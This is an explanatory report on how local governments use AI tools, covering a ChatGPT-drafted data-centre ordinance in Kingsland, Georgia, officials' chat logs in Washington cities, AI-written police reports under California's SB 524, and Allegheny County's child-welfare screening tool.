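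Kingsland's draft ordinance allowed larger data centres only in light and "heavy industrial" zones, but the city's code has no heavy industrial district. Anyone who compared the draft with the city's list of zones could have caught this. The ordinance otherwise looked thorough. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists a special permit for major data centres, a distance of 500 feet from residential zones (300 in some cases), day and night noise limits, and required plans for power, sewage and stormwater.

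Kingsland's ordinance also required closed-loop cooling systems, which reuse the same water, but let the city manager waive the requirement. DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* instead lets the Department of Watershed Management approve other equipment if the applicant shows that it reduces water use. If Spell pasted that version into ChatGPT, a technical decision moved from a water department to the city manager during drafting. He may have used a different version, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT made the change. Either way, the clause gave discretion to the official who submitted the ordinance, and the council approved it without knowing how it had got there.

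Kingsland had also failed to hold a required public hearing. Georgia requires local governments to hold one before changing zoning rules and to advertise it in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days ahead, as GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025) explains. Eleven days after the vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres.

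Spell learned of the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while writing a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" but maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reported that he recommended a moratorium on data centres. Tovey withdrew his request after the commander of a nearby submarine base urged the city to hold off, and the council later rescinded the ordinance.

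There is no evidence that ChatGPT caused the missed hearing. Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded its data centre ordinances in November 2025 because it had advertised them too late, and GPB's report does not mention AI. But Spell often did the work of an in-house lawyer himself, and a lawyer who drafted a zoning ordinance for Kingsland might well have reminded him about the hearing.

Accountability worked in one respect. A named official had submitted the ordinance, outsiders challenged him, he apologised, and the council reversed its vote. But this happened months before Hsieh published the transcripts, so the people questioning Spell in spring, who could ask about the hearing, had no reason to ask whether any official had chosen the noise limits or the cooling waiver.

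### Letters and plans in Everett and Bellingham

The Washington logs show more modest uses by many more people. Sanford (2025) obtained thousands of pages of them while reporting *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS. He asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT conversations, and Everett and Bellingham answered fastest and most fully. Staff mostly used ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets, summarise notes and soften the tone of emails. They also used it to write speeches, policy documents, replies to auditors and parts of each city's comprehensive plan, which guides future development.

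Some of the letters went out in a mayor's name. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, sent the state a letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Her assistant had given ChatGPT the state's call for proposals and asked for a letter with some facts about violence in Native communities. About half the sentences in the final version matched the chatbot's output in full or in part. ChatGPT also wrote an entire letter from Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, urging a congressman to sponsor a bill to help cities buy police drones. A member of her administration had supplied a three-sentence prompt. Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her that ChatGPT wrote the letter, but said she was comfortable with their use of AI.

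Residents also received text written by ChatGPT. When an older man in Bellingham emailed the city to say he could not afford his utilities, an official pasted the message into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". The reply included the sentence "I hear your frustration." It did not affect any law or fee, but the man might reasonably have assumed that someone at the city sympathized with him.

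State guidance called for labels on AI-generated government documents. In July 2024, Everett's IT department also told employees to label any AI-generated material released to outside audiences "for the purpose of public policy decision making". None of the records Sanford reviewed had a label, including several from Everett that were written after the instruction. Franklin thought people would want to know when a government uses AI. Lund doubted labels would be necessary in the long run, because "AI is becoming everywhere all the time".

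Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, distinguished between AI-generated text, which a chatbot produces from little more than a prompt, and AI-assisted text, which starts from existing documents or which a person substantially revises. Kingsland's data centre ordinance is hard to classify this way. It might count as AI-assisted because it started from DeKalb's draft, but ChatGPT wrote or edited most of it.

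Staff in Washington often checked the output and caught mistakes. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist. It also repeatedly miscalculated the share of residents in each racial group who struggled with housing costs, until an Everett employee told it, "Do not hallucinate." The city council later approved updates to the plan that contained long passages from ChatGPT, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published documents. Franklin credited the number of people who oversee such a plan. Kingsland has far fewer people to do that, which may explain much of the difference between the two cities.

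By August 2025, when Sanford published, both cities were adopting formal policies on staff use of AI. Everett was moving employees to Microsoft Copilot for security and compatibility, and requiring them to apply for an exemption to use another tool. According to Poynter's *Is your mayor using ChatGPT?*, Bellingham staff had used ChatGPT to help write the city's draft AI policy.

### Chat logs as decision records

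The logs are unusually detailed decision records. If Spell had asked a colleague in person to make an email sound less like an admission, nobody outside city government would have found out. The logs also record good work that would not be visible in a finished document. When ChatGPT analysed public comments on Everett's draft plan, it described 29 of them as showing concern about rapid development. An employee read the comments, saw general support for more housing, and told ChatGPT that its analysis looked wrong.

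The chat logs are less reliable as evidence of what the city finally did. A log from Everett contains a speech for the mayor to give at a meeting of Sound Transit, the regional transport agency, but video shows that she said something only vaguely similar. A reader needs the final text as well as the chat, and neither records the phone calls and meetings in between.

The larger weakness is that nobody designed the logs as public records. ChatGPT saves conversations for the convenience of logged-in users. Lund told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude, a chatbot from Anthropic, but the city released none of her chats because she had not logged in and the services had not saved them. Washington law requires officials to keep most kinds of records, but Lund considered her chats "transitory". She said she now makes sure to log in.

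Even a saved chat may be hard for a city to retrieve. Several of the Washington logs end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export the history, apparently in response to Sanford's request, so the employees whose conduct he was examining had to collect the evidence themselves. Spell could hand over his sessions because he controlled the account. If an official leaves or refuses to cooperate, the city may be unable to get into an account the official opened privately.

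Courts have begun to settle whether a city must release records held by an outside company, in disputes about records other than chats. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* discusses a North Carolina case in which a city refused to release survey results, arguing that it did not possess them and could not demand them from its contractor, EY. The Court of Appeals ruled that constructive possession, an immediate right to obtain the records, was enough. By that reasoning, a city could not withhold chats merely because they are stored on a technology company's servers. The city's right to the chats is clearer if it pays for the account than if an employee signed up at home. The ruling applies only in North Carolina.

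Cities can avoid much of the problem by giving staff work accounts. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell employees to create an account used only for city business, cite AI, and record each use on a form. The forms are easier to search than thousands of chats, but they may not contain the prompt, and busy employees may not fill them in. A California statute goes further for police reports, requiring police to sign them and keep AI drafts.

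Complete logs could also make officials more guarded. The prompt about not sounding as if the city had broken the law embarrassed Spell nationally, and other city managers will have noticed that he had cooperated more fully than anyone else Hsieh asked. Some will conclude that they should log out before using ChatGPT. Requiring officials to keep the chats they use to draft formal documents such as ordinances, with looser rules for routine emails, would reduce that temptation but not remove it.

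### Drafting help or an undisclosed author

Officials copied laws from one another long before chatbots existed. The American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice* compares the usual way of drafting zoning text to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks of a story. Planners take the structure of an existing rule, their own or a neighbour's, and put in new standards. ChatGPT is good at reproducing the form of an ordinance, which greatly helps small cities that cannot afford a lawyer for every text. Councillors do not usually ask who typed a draft. On this view, they can read the draft themselves and are accountable for what they pass.

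However, the planning association adds that the specific standards should ideally come from a participatory planning process. DeKalb had been doing some of that work. Its planners were working with the water department on consumption and had relied on information from the power company, a regional commission and data centre developers (DeKalb County, 2025). Its planning commission had yet to vote on the text. Kingsland took the resulting rules without doing the equivalent work locally. A clerk copying the rules by hand could have made the same mistake, but would have had to read them.

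A model ordinance also has a known source, so councillors can look up the original, see what their staff changed and ask why. When ChatGPT supplies a fee or a distance, there may be no original to compare it with and no colleague who remembers choosing it. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. A councillor who knew that ChatGPT had drafted the Kingsland ordinance would have had good reason to ask who had checked it against the zoning code.

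Rosário gave the bluntest argument for secrecy. In an Associated Press interview quoted in Slashdot's *Brazilian City Enacts an Ordinance That Was Secretly Written By ChatGPT*, he predicted that his proposal would never have reached a vote if he had revealed that ChatGPT wrote it, and said it would be unfair to the population to risk losing it for that reason. He may be right that prejudice would have defeated a sensible ordinance. But if knowing about ChatGPT's role would have changed his colleagues' decision, he made part of that decision for them by withholding it.

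Georgia politicians have since begun to argue openly about disclosure. In June 2026, after strange AI-generated images appeared on Atlanta's official social media pages, the council passed a resolution to restrain the city's use of AI in public communications (Abusaid, *‘AI slop’ resolution seeks to reel in city’s use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September, two Fulton County commissioners clashed over AI before a meeting whose agenda, one commissioner said, included items drafted wholly or partly by AI (WSB-TV, *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds*, 2026). The Florida League of Cities' *How Cities Can Communicate Clearly and Honestly About AI Use* (2026) advises members not to hide their use of AI, because residents may react worse if they first hear of it from the news.

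A label alone achieves little, especially if Lund is right that AI will soon be in everything. Clearfield, Utah, does better. Its published council minutes name the two AI tools that helped produce them, and the City Recorder is responsible for final approval, according to the Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights Meetings and Minutes* (2025). Readers know how the city made the document and whom to ask about a mistake. An ordinance needs more explanation than minutes do because it contains choices, not just a record of what has already happened.

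Officials make some policy choices when they write the prompt. KGOU's *Lawton mayor uses ChatGPT to craft shelter policy* (2025) reported that the mayor of Lawton, Oklahoma, asked ChatGPT how to spend federal money on homelessness "without attracting more homeless". ChatGPT recommended avoiding highly visible outreach and new shelters that might draw new clients, and giving priority to people who had lived in Lawton before they became homeless. The council accepted the recommendations unanimously. The controversial judgement was the mayor's own, and a note that AI had helped would not have revealed it.

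A useful disclosure to Kingsland's council could have fitted on one page. It would have named DeKalb's draft as the source, attached the prompt, listed the provisions ChatGPT added or changed, and named the employee who checked each against local law. Preparing it would have taken longer than the drafting, and councillors might still have ignored it, but it would probably have revealed the missing industrial district.

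A public hearing brings more readers to a draft ordinance. The mayor of Statesboro, another Georgia city, told residents that work on its data centre ordinance had begun months earlier and that this was the second hearing, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*. The council approved the ordinance despite their opposition. Floore and other residents of Kingsland had no such chance to question their city's text before the vote, whether a person or an AI had written it.

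## AI-written police reports and California's signature rule

Kingsland had no rule about drafting with AI, but California has had one for police reports since January 2026. Officers who use AI must say so in the report and sign to verify the facts, and their department must keep the AI's first draft. The rule combines named sign-off with a decision record. The best-known product it affects is Draft One, which writes reports from body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to US police departments, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports.

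Prosecutors read police reports when deciding whether to charge someone, defence lawyers look for inconsistencies in them, and judges and juries use them to reconstruct events months later, according to comments by Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Jesse Arreguín, the state senator behind the California law, said in his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that a report "can influence whether or not the state takes away someone's freedom". An officer who decides what to put in a report has discretion over what a prosecutor first learns about an incident.

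### From audio to report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. The officer then:

1. chooses one or more recordings, normally their own
2. enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest
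3. picks a length, from about 200 words to 600–800
4. types or speaks extra details if they wish, with prompts that the software generates from the transcript
5. reads the draft, then inserts it into the report or discards it
6. fills the gaps marked "[INSERT]" and corrects mistakes
7. types their name under a statement about the report.

In the default statement, the officer acknowledges using Draft One and says they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it accurately represents their recollection. The officer also agrees to testify to its accuracy if needed. Departments can change this wording.

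Draft One uses only the audio. If nobody mentions the smell of alcohol or a hand moving towards a pocket, the draft will leave it out unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to say aloud what they observe and decide during an incident.

The software makes many choices that officers used to make. It selects which parts of a long conversation to include in 400 words, puts them in order and chooses the verbs. By default it writes in the first person, so its choices read like the officer's own account. EFF gives the example of someone who keeps saying "yeah" to show they are listening, which a draft could present as agreement or even a confession. The choices can also involve legal matters. According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, a Texas sheriff's office used Draft One for a report about its search for a woman who had had a self-administered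 abortion, partly to summarise a discussion of the legal implications.

Errors can enter a report before the AI starts drafting it. The ACLU (2024) warned that transcription software has trouble with African American Vernacular English and possibly with accents, and that a language model may compound the errors when it turns the transcript into a narrative. In Heber City, Utah, an AI report-writing tool picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Any officer would notice an error that obvious, but could much more easily miss a misunderstood "yeah".

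### Optional safeguards

Axon lets each department choose how much checking to require. One setting adds absurd sentences to the draft, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and the officer must delete them before submitting the report. Another requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. By default, officers cannot use Draft One for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest, but a department can allow both.

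These settings catch officers who do not read the draft at all, but an officer can delete the squirrels without checking any other sentence against what happened. In a 400-word draft, a 10% minimum means changing 40 words. An officer can reach that by moving or deleting a few sentences or filling in the marked gaps, because Axon counts all of these as changes. Officers who use another company's records system can copy up to half of the draft into it, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

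Some departments don't use the safeguards. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discussed journalist Tekendra Parmar's investigation for Mother Jones, which found that many departments trying Draft One did not disclose using AI to write reports. Small departments may also struggle to judge which settings they need. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few IT staff.

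### Speed and quality

Axon claims that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Among early customers, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took 8 minutes on average with Draft One and 23 without it, while officers in Campbell, California, estimated that it saved them about 50 hours in the first month, according to KQED. But a comparison like Fort Collins's can mislead if officers use the tool mainly for simple incidents.

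Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, ran a randomised trial among 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They registered their plan in advance, gave only some officers access to Draft One, and used time stamps to measure how long reports took. Officers with the tool were no faster. A trial of that size could miss a small time saving, but it would probably have shown a difference if the tool had halved the time.

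Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because police found that it did not save significant time. According to EFF, the deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the benefit. The safeguards may conflict with the main reason for buying the product, because officers save less time when they check drafts more carefully.

Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, also had problems with a related tool in a more recent seven-month test. The tool, Axon's Form One, fills in names, number plates and other fields. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of errors, according to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quoted. Axon said Lafayette had an early version.

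The evidence on quality is mixed. Axon (2024) reported that Draft One's narratives scored significantly better than officers' own for terminology and coherence. Adams and other researchers (2026) tested quality independently by asking 92 officers of sergeant rank or above, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports, to assess reports from a randomised trial. Of the 80 reports, 20 were written with Draft One, and the reviewers did not know which. The reviewers gave 354 ratings in total.

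The reviewers guessed which reports involved AI no better than chance. They found no difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), a drop from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six dimensions. If each dimension were as likely to favour one group as the other, the chance of all six favouring the same group would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.031.

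Neither result is very strong. With six dimensions tested, one result at 0.038 could well be due to chance. The second calculation treats the dimensions as independent, but a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several. The study also measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, which may differ from how many errors they contained. Still, it doesn't support the idea that Draft One makes reports more accurate.

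More worryingly, reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports less complete but would have approved them just as often as the others, only about 22% of the time. Missing information is the weakness one would expect from a tool that works only from a transcript. A department therefore cannot assume that a supervisor's approval will make up for an officer's poor checking. Axon has changed the product since the 2024 trial, for instance by adding the prompts for extra details, so a new trial could find something different.

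### Missing drafts

If a report contains a mistake, a supervisor or court may want to know whether the officer or the software introduced it. In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on police records, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept neither its first draft nor a log of the officer's edits. The draft disappeared once the officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window.

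An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. So Axon had considered keeping this evidence and decided against it, partly because someone might ask to see it. City offices lose chatbot logs for less deliberate reasons.

Some departments could not identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 AI-assisted reports from about four months because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon, the supplier, kept track of them itself, and it exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

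Axon defended Draft One's design in a statement to Ars Technica, published in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company said that Draft One mirrored ordinary report writing, in which departments have long kept only the final, approved report, and that officers remained fully responsible for the content. Another Axon manager said that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft.

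EFF replied that a word-processor draft comes from one person, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. This seems right, because a sentence that an officer writes and then deletes records a change of mind, while Draft One may produce a sentence the officer never had in mind.

Axon has since changed the product. Its guide describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that lets US departments keep the original AI draft. Axon says the feature supports new legislation. The setting is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. Draft One saves only the text as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report, not any edited versions. Departments can now also produce a report of Draft One use across all their officers, an option EFF could not find in 2025.

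### What the California statute requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. It added section 13663 to the California Penal Code, requiring every law enforcement agency in the state to maintain a policy on AI-written reports. The table compares the section's main requirements with what Draft One provides.

| Duty | Section 13663 | Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." | Optional header or footer, which the officer can delete |
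| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct" | Typed name under a statement that the department can reword |
| First draft | The agency keeps it for as long as the official report | Optional storage, off by default |
| Audit trail | Identifies who used AI and any video or audio footage used | Logs the user and the recordings |

The disclosure can appear on each page or within the body of the text. It names the program but does not mark the AI-written passages, so a reader cannot tell whether AI wrote one sentence or the whole report.

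As enacted, SB 524 requires a department to keep only "the first draft created", which it defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A department can therefore discard everything between that draft and the signed report. Summaries of the law disagree on this point. The law firm LCW says in *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* that departments must keep all drafts, which was true of an earlier version of the bill, reproduced by LegiPlex.

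LCW also says that the audit trail must show who made edits. Another version of the bill required this, according to BillTrack50 (2025), but the enacted text does not. When several people work on a report, a sergeant could therefore request or make a change without the required trail showing it.

The definition of a first draft may leave it unclear which version a department must keep, because an officer can discard a draft, add details and generate another. The words "first" and "initial" suggest that the department must keep the discarded draft, but Axon describes saving the version that the officer reviewed before inserting it, which might be the second or third. One setting deletes drafts when the related footage expires. Axon warns departments not to use it if they have to keep reports for longer than footage.

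Under the statute, an AI draft does not count as an officer's statement, though the signed report can. If the two differ, a defence lawyer therefore cannot treat the draft as the officer's earlier account. This is reasonable, since the officer may have rejected the draft immediately. The section does not bar the defence from seeing the draft or using it in other ways, such as to ask why the officer changed it.

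The law covers software that drafts reports from body-camera or dashboard-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. It may not cover a general chatbot that writes a report from an officer's typed notes. It also sets no penalty for a department that fails to comply.

Utah's law took effect before California's, on 7 May 2025 according to BillTrack50, but it requires less. It requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author has read the report and reviewed it for accuracy, but departments need not keep a draft. The certification is also weaker than California's, which has officers verify that the facts are true. A Utah officer who reads the report carefully but misses an error has not made a false certification.

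A Utah bill, the Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made police departments publish which optional safeguards their software offered and whether they required them, ignored them or let employees turn them off. Residents could then have asked why their police didn't require a minimum amount of editing. The state senate passed the bill 28–0, but it did not become law, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

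### Compliance and prosecutors

Little is publicly known about how well California departments follow the law. In *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department adopts the law's main duties as its own rules and reminds staff that they are responsible for the contents of their reports. A written policy satisfies part of the statute, but does not show whether officers add the disclosure or the department has turned on draft storage.

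Outsiders will find this hard to check because California exempts police reports from public disclosure, as EFF explains in its guide to requesting such records. A criminal court is therefore the body most likely to examine a retained draft, if a defence lawyer obtains it. No prominent ruling has yet settled what should happen when a department fails to keep the draft.

Prosecutors can act without a new law. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI assistance, though it hoped they would become reliable. This ban has more force than a disclosure rule because police need prosecutors to use their reports, but it may be hard to enforce if experienced supervisors cannot recognise AI-assisted writing. Other prosecutors have been less strict. In September 2026, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan,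 which includes Detroit, urged caution as a small but growing number of the state's police departments adopted the tools, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

### What the signature and the draft can prove

Suppose an officer stops a driver and asks to search the car. The driver says "yeah" while the officer is still explaining, and the signed report reads, "The driver agreed to the search." At trial, the driver denies agreeing.

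By signing, the officer attests that the sentence is true and takes responsibility for it, even though software wrote it. Police departments took this view before the law. A spokeswoman for the police in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword (2025) that every report was the full responsibility of the officer who wrote it, with or without Draft One. But the signature does not show that the officer compared the sentence with the recording, or even read it.

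EFF worries that an officer whose testimony differs from the report can say that the AI wrote the passage and that they failed to edit it properly. Carelessness is a less serious offence than lying under oath. Without the AI's original draft, a court would have trouble testing the officer's claim.

The retained draft helps show whether the AI introduced the wording. If the driver "said yeah" in the draft but "agreed" in the signed report, someone changed the wording after the software produced it, and the officer cannot blame the AI. If "agreed" appears in both, the excuse is more plausible, although the officer still verified a false statement.

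A department could also compare many drafts with the final reports, which might reveal an officer who never changes anything of substance or a kind of mistake that the software often makes. Axon is already developing a way for Draft One to learn each department's preferred style and formatting, so that officers have fewer routine edits, according to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*. Supervisors could use the same records to look for factual errors.

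However, the first draft can mislead readers about where a claim came from. Before generating it, the officer might have typed "driver consented" in the box for extra details, and Draft One would have worked that into the narrative. Axon does not store what officers type or say at this stage, and the log records only that they provided something. Anyone who later compared the first draft with the final report would find the claim of consent in both and might blame the software for the officer's own claim. The statute makes this mistake more likely because it describes the first draft as the work of AI alone.

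A harder problem is that the draft may change the officer's memory. An officer who reads "the driver agreed" soon after the stop may come to remember an agreement, sign the report honestly and repeat it in court. The draft would match the report, but neither the draft nor the signature would show what the officer remembered before reading it. Body-camera footage can establish what the driver said, but it is less useful for what the officer smelled, suspected or saw outside the frame, and those observations may be the legal justification for a stop.

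The ACLU says the contamination of officers' memories is not solvable even in theory. It may be right that nobody can prevent this once officers read a draft, but a department could make it easier to detect by having officers record a short account first and keeping that account. Draft One already prompts officers to add details first, but Axon tells them to treat these as an "informal memo for your eyes only" and then discards them. If departments stored these notes, defence lawyers would ask for them, and some officers would write less or skip the step. Requiring a proper account would avoid that, but officers would then have to write much of the report before using the software.

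## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County and experiments on human review

An officer's signature on an AI-written police report shows that the officer accepted the software's wording, but not how closely they checked it. Researchers have been able to study this kind of checking much more closely in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that assigns risk scores to reports of suspected neglect. The county has shared its records with outside researchers, including records from a period when the software displayed wrong scores.

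### How the tool scores a report

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse. Most reports allege something else, such as neglect or a parent's drug use, and the county may choose whether to investigate them. A call screener gathers the facts and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. The county uses the score only for these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of those that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

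Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's history in the county's databases, but they had little guidance on how to weigh it, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that these screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

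The model estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. It draws on child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records for everyone named in the report, but does not use race. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the designers dropped that prediction in 2018, partly because families in custody disputes scored highly when relatives repeatedly reported them.

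Scores run from 1 to 20, and each covers 5% of the children in the data used to build the model, so a 20 means the top 5% of predicted risk. The software uses the highest score of any child in the household, so a family with four children has four chances to reach 18. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of the children in the data, but 24% of reports met the county's high-risk rule in 2019.

The county's rules, as they stood in April 2024, determine what the screener sees:

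| Highest score and ages | What the screener sees | Default | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate | Supervisor |
| 1–12, with all children aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Do not investigate | Supervisor |
| Anything else | The score | None | Not applicable |

Supervisors who dismiss a high-risk report have to justify the decision in writing. Investigators and caseworkers who later deal with the family never see the score.

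Managers can change these rules without changing the model. In 2019, the low-risk default applied only to scores below 11 in families whose children were all at least 12, about 4% of reports. By 2024, it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as 7. Screeners once had to form their own view of a report about a nine-year-old with a score of 10, but they now start with a recommendation to take no action. The department says its leadership drove such changes, with input from frontline staff and its own analysis.

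The tool is only moderately accurate. In randomly chosen pairs of one child whom a court later removed from home and one whom it did not, the 2019 version ranked the removed child higher about 76% of the time. The figure was 74% for Black children and 77% for others. Officials and judges decide which children to remove, so the tool might be predicting their decisions instead of the danger to children.

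Vaithianathan and colleagues tested this using hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. As a check, they made the same comparison for cancer, which neglect does not cause, and found no clear link overall. But among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, and the confidence interval excluded 1. The score may therefore partly reflect which families use hospitals, at least for that group.

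At the end of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use and as supporting professional judgement without replacing it.

### Seventeen months of wrong scores

From August 2016 to December 2017, a fault gave the model wrong values for some of its inputs, often a zero where a family had a record. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced for 11,802 reports on which screeners had a choice.

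At the time, a high enough score triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could still cancel. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that showed this flag, but only 57% of those that showed it by mistake. They also did well when the software understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

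This is good evidence that staff did not blindly follow the software, but they still investigated more than half of the families it had flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed investigating, because the correct score was also an estimate. Staff were better at noticing children the tool had missed than at sparing families it had wrongly flagged. Below the highest scores, they were hardly less likely to investigate a family whose score was too high.

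The figures also do not prove that screeners noticed any errors. Someone who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would have agreed with the correct score more often than with the faulty one. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that, after the tool arrived, the investigation rate for cases that deserved the mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. So staff did use the score, but they seem not to have depended on it.

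The screeners' good decisions did not fix the software. Screeners saw only a final score, so they could not spot a wrong zero in a family's jail or welfare history unless they checked the original record. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but they worry that staff would have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

### Screeners and racial disparities

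In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed that, in that case, every child with a score of 15 or more would have been investigated. They also observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors.

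Shortly before the paper's publication, the county told the researchers that it had used different data for its own analysis. Some of the identification numbers in the researchers' files were unreliable, so the county supplied a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with it. The table gives both sets of results.

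| Measure | Original analysis | Rerun on the county's data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool: Black and white children investigated | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
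| Gap | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy of tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The rerun still supported the main finding that staff using the tool treated Black and white children more alike than the tool alone would have. Staff told the researchers that they looked at the whole report and adjusted for the tool's limitations. But the rerun reversed the comparison of accuracy, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell whether staff or the tool was more accurate. They counted a decision as accurate if an investigated child was later removed or reported again, or if a child whose report was dismissed was not. Screeners were often trying to judge something else, such as whether a child was safe that night.

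The rerun also makes the tool look less important, because the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool was introduced to 7.1 points after. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, since the county never meant to use it without people. They are right, but the comparison is still useful to a council whose finance department later asks whether it needs as many screeners. Critics of the tool have worried about that kind of saving.

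Supervisors exercised substantial discretion over mandatory investigations. Estimates of how often they cancelled one range from 21% of children in Cheng and colleagues' data to about a third in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, though the two teams counted cases differently and covered different periods.

### What screeners knew about the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched screeners at work and interviewed them. Screeners used the details of an allegation to explain what had caused the situation, then decided whether the tool's score made sense. According to the county's review of the research, they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some ran the tool again with slightly different information to see what changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it.

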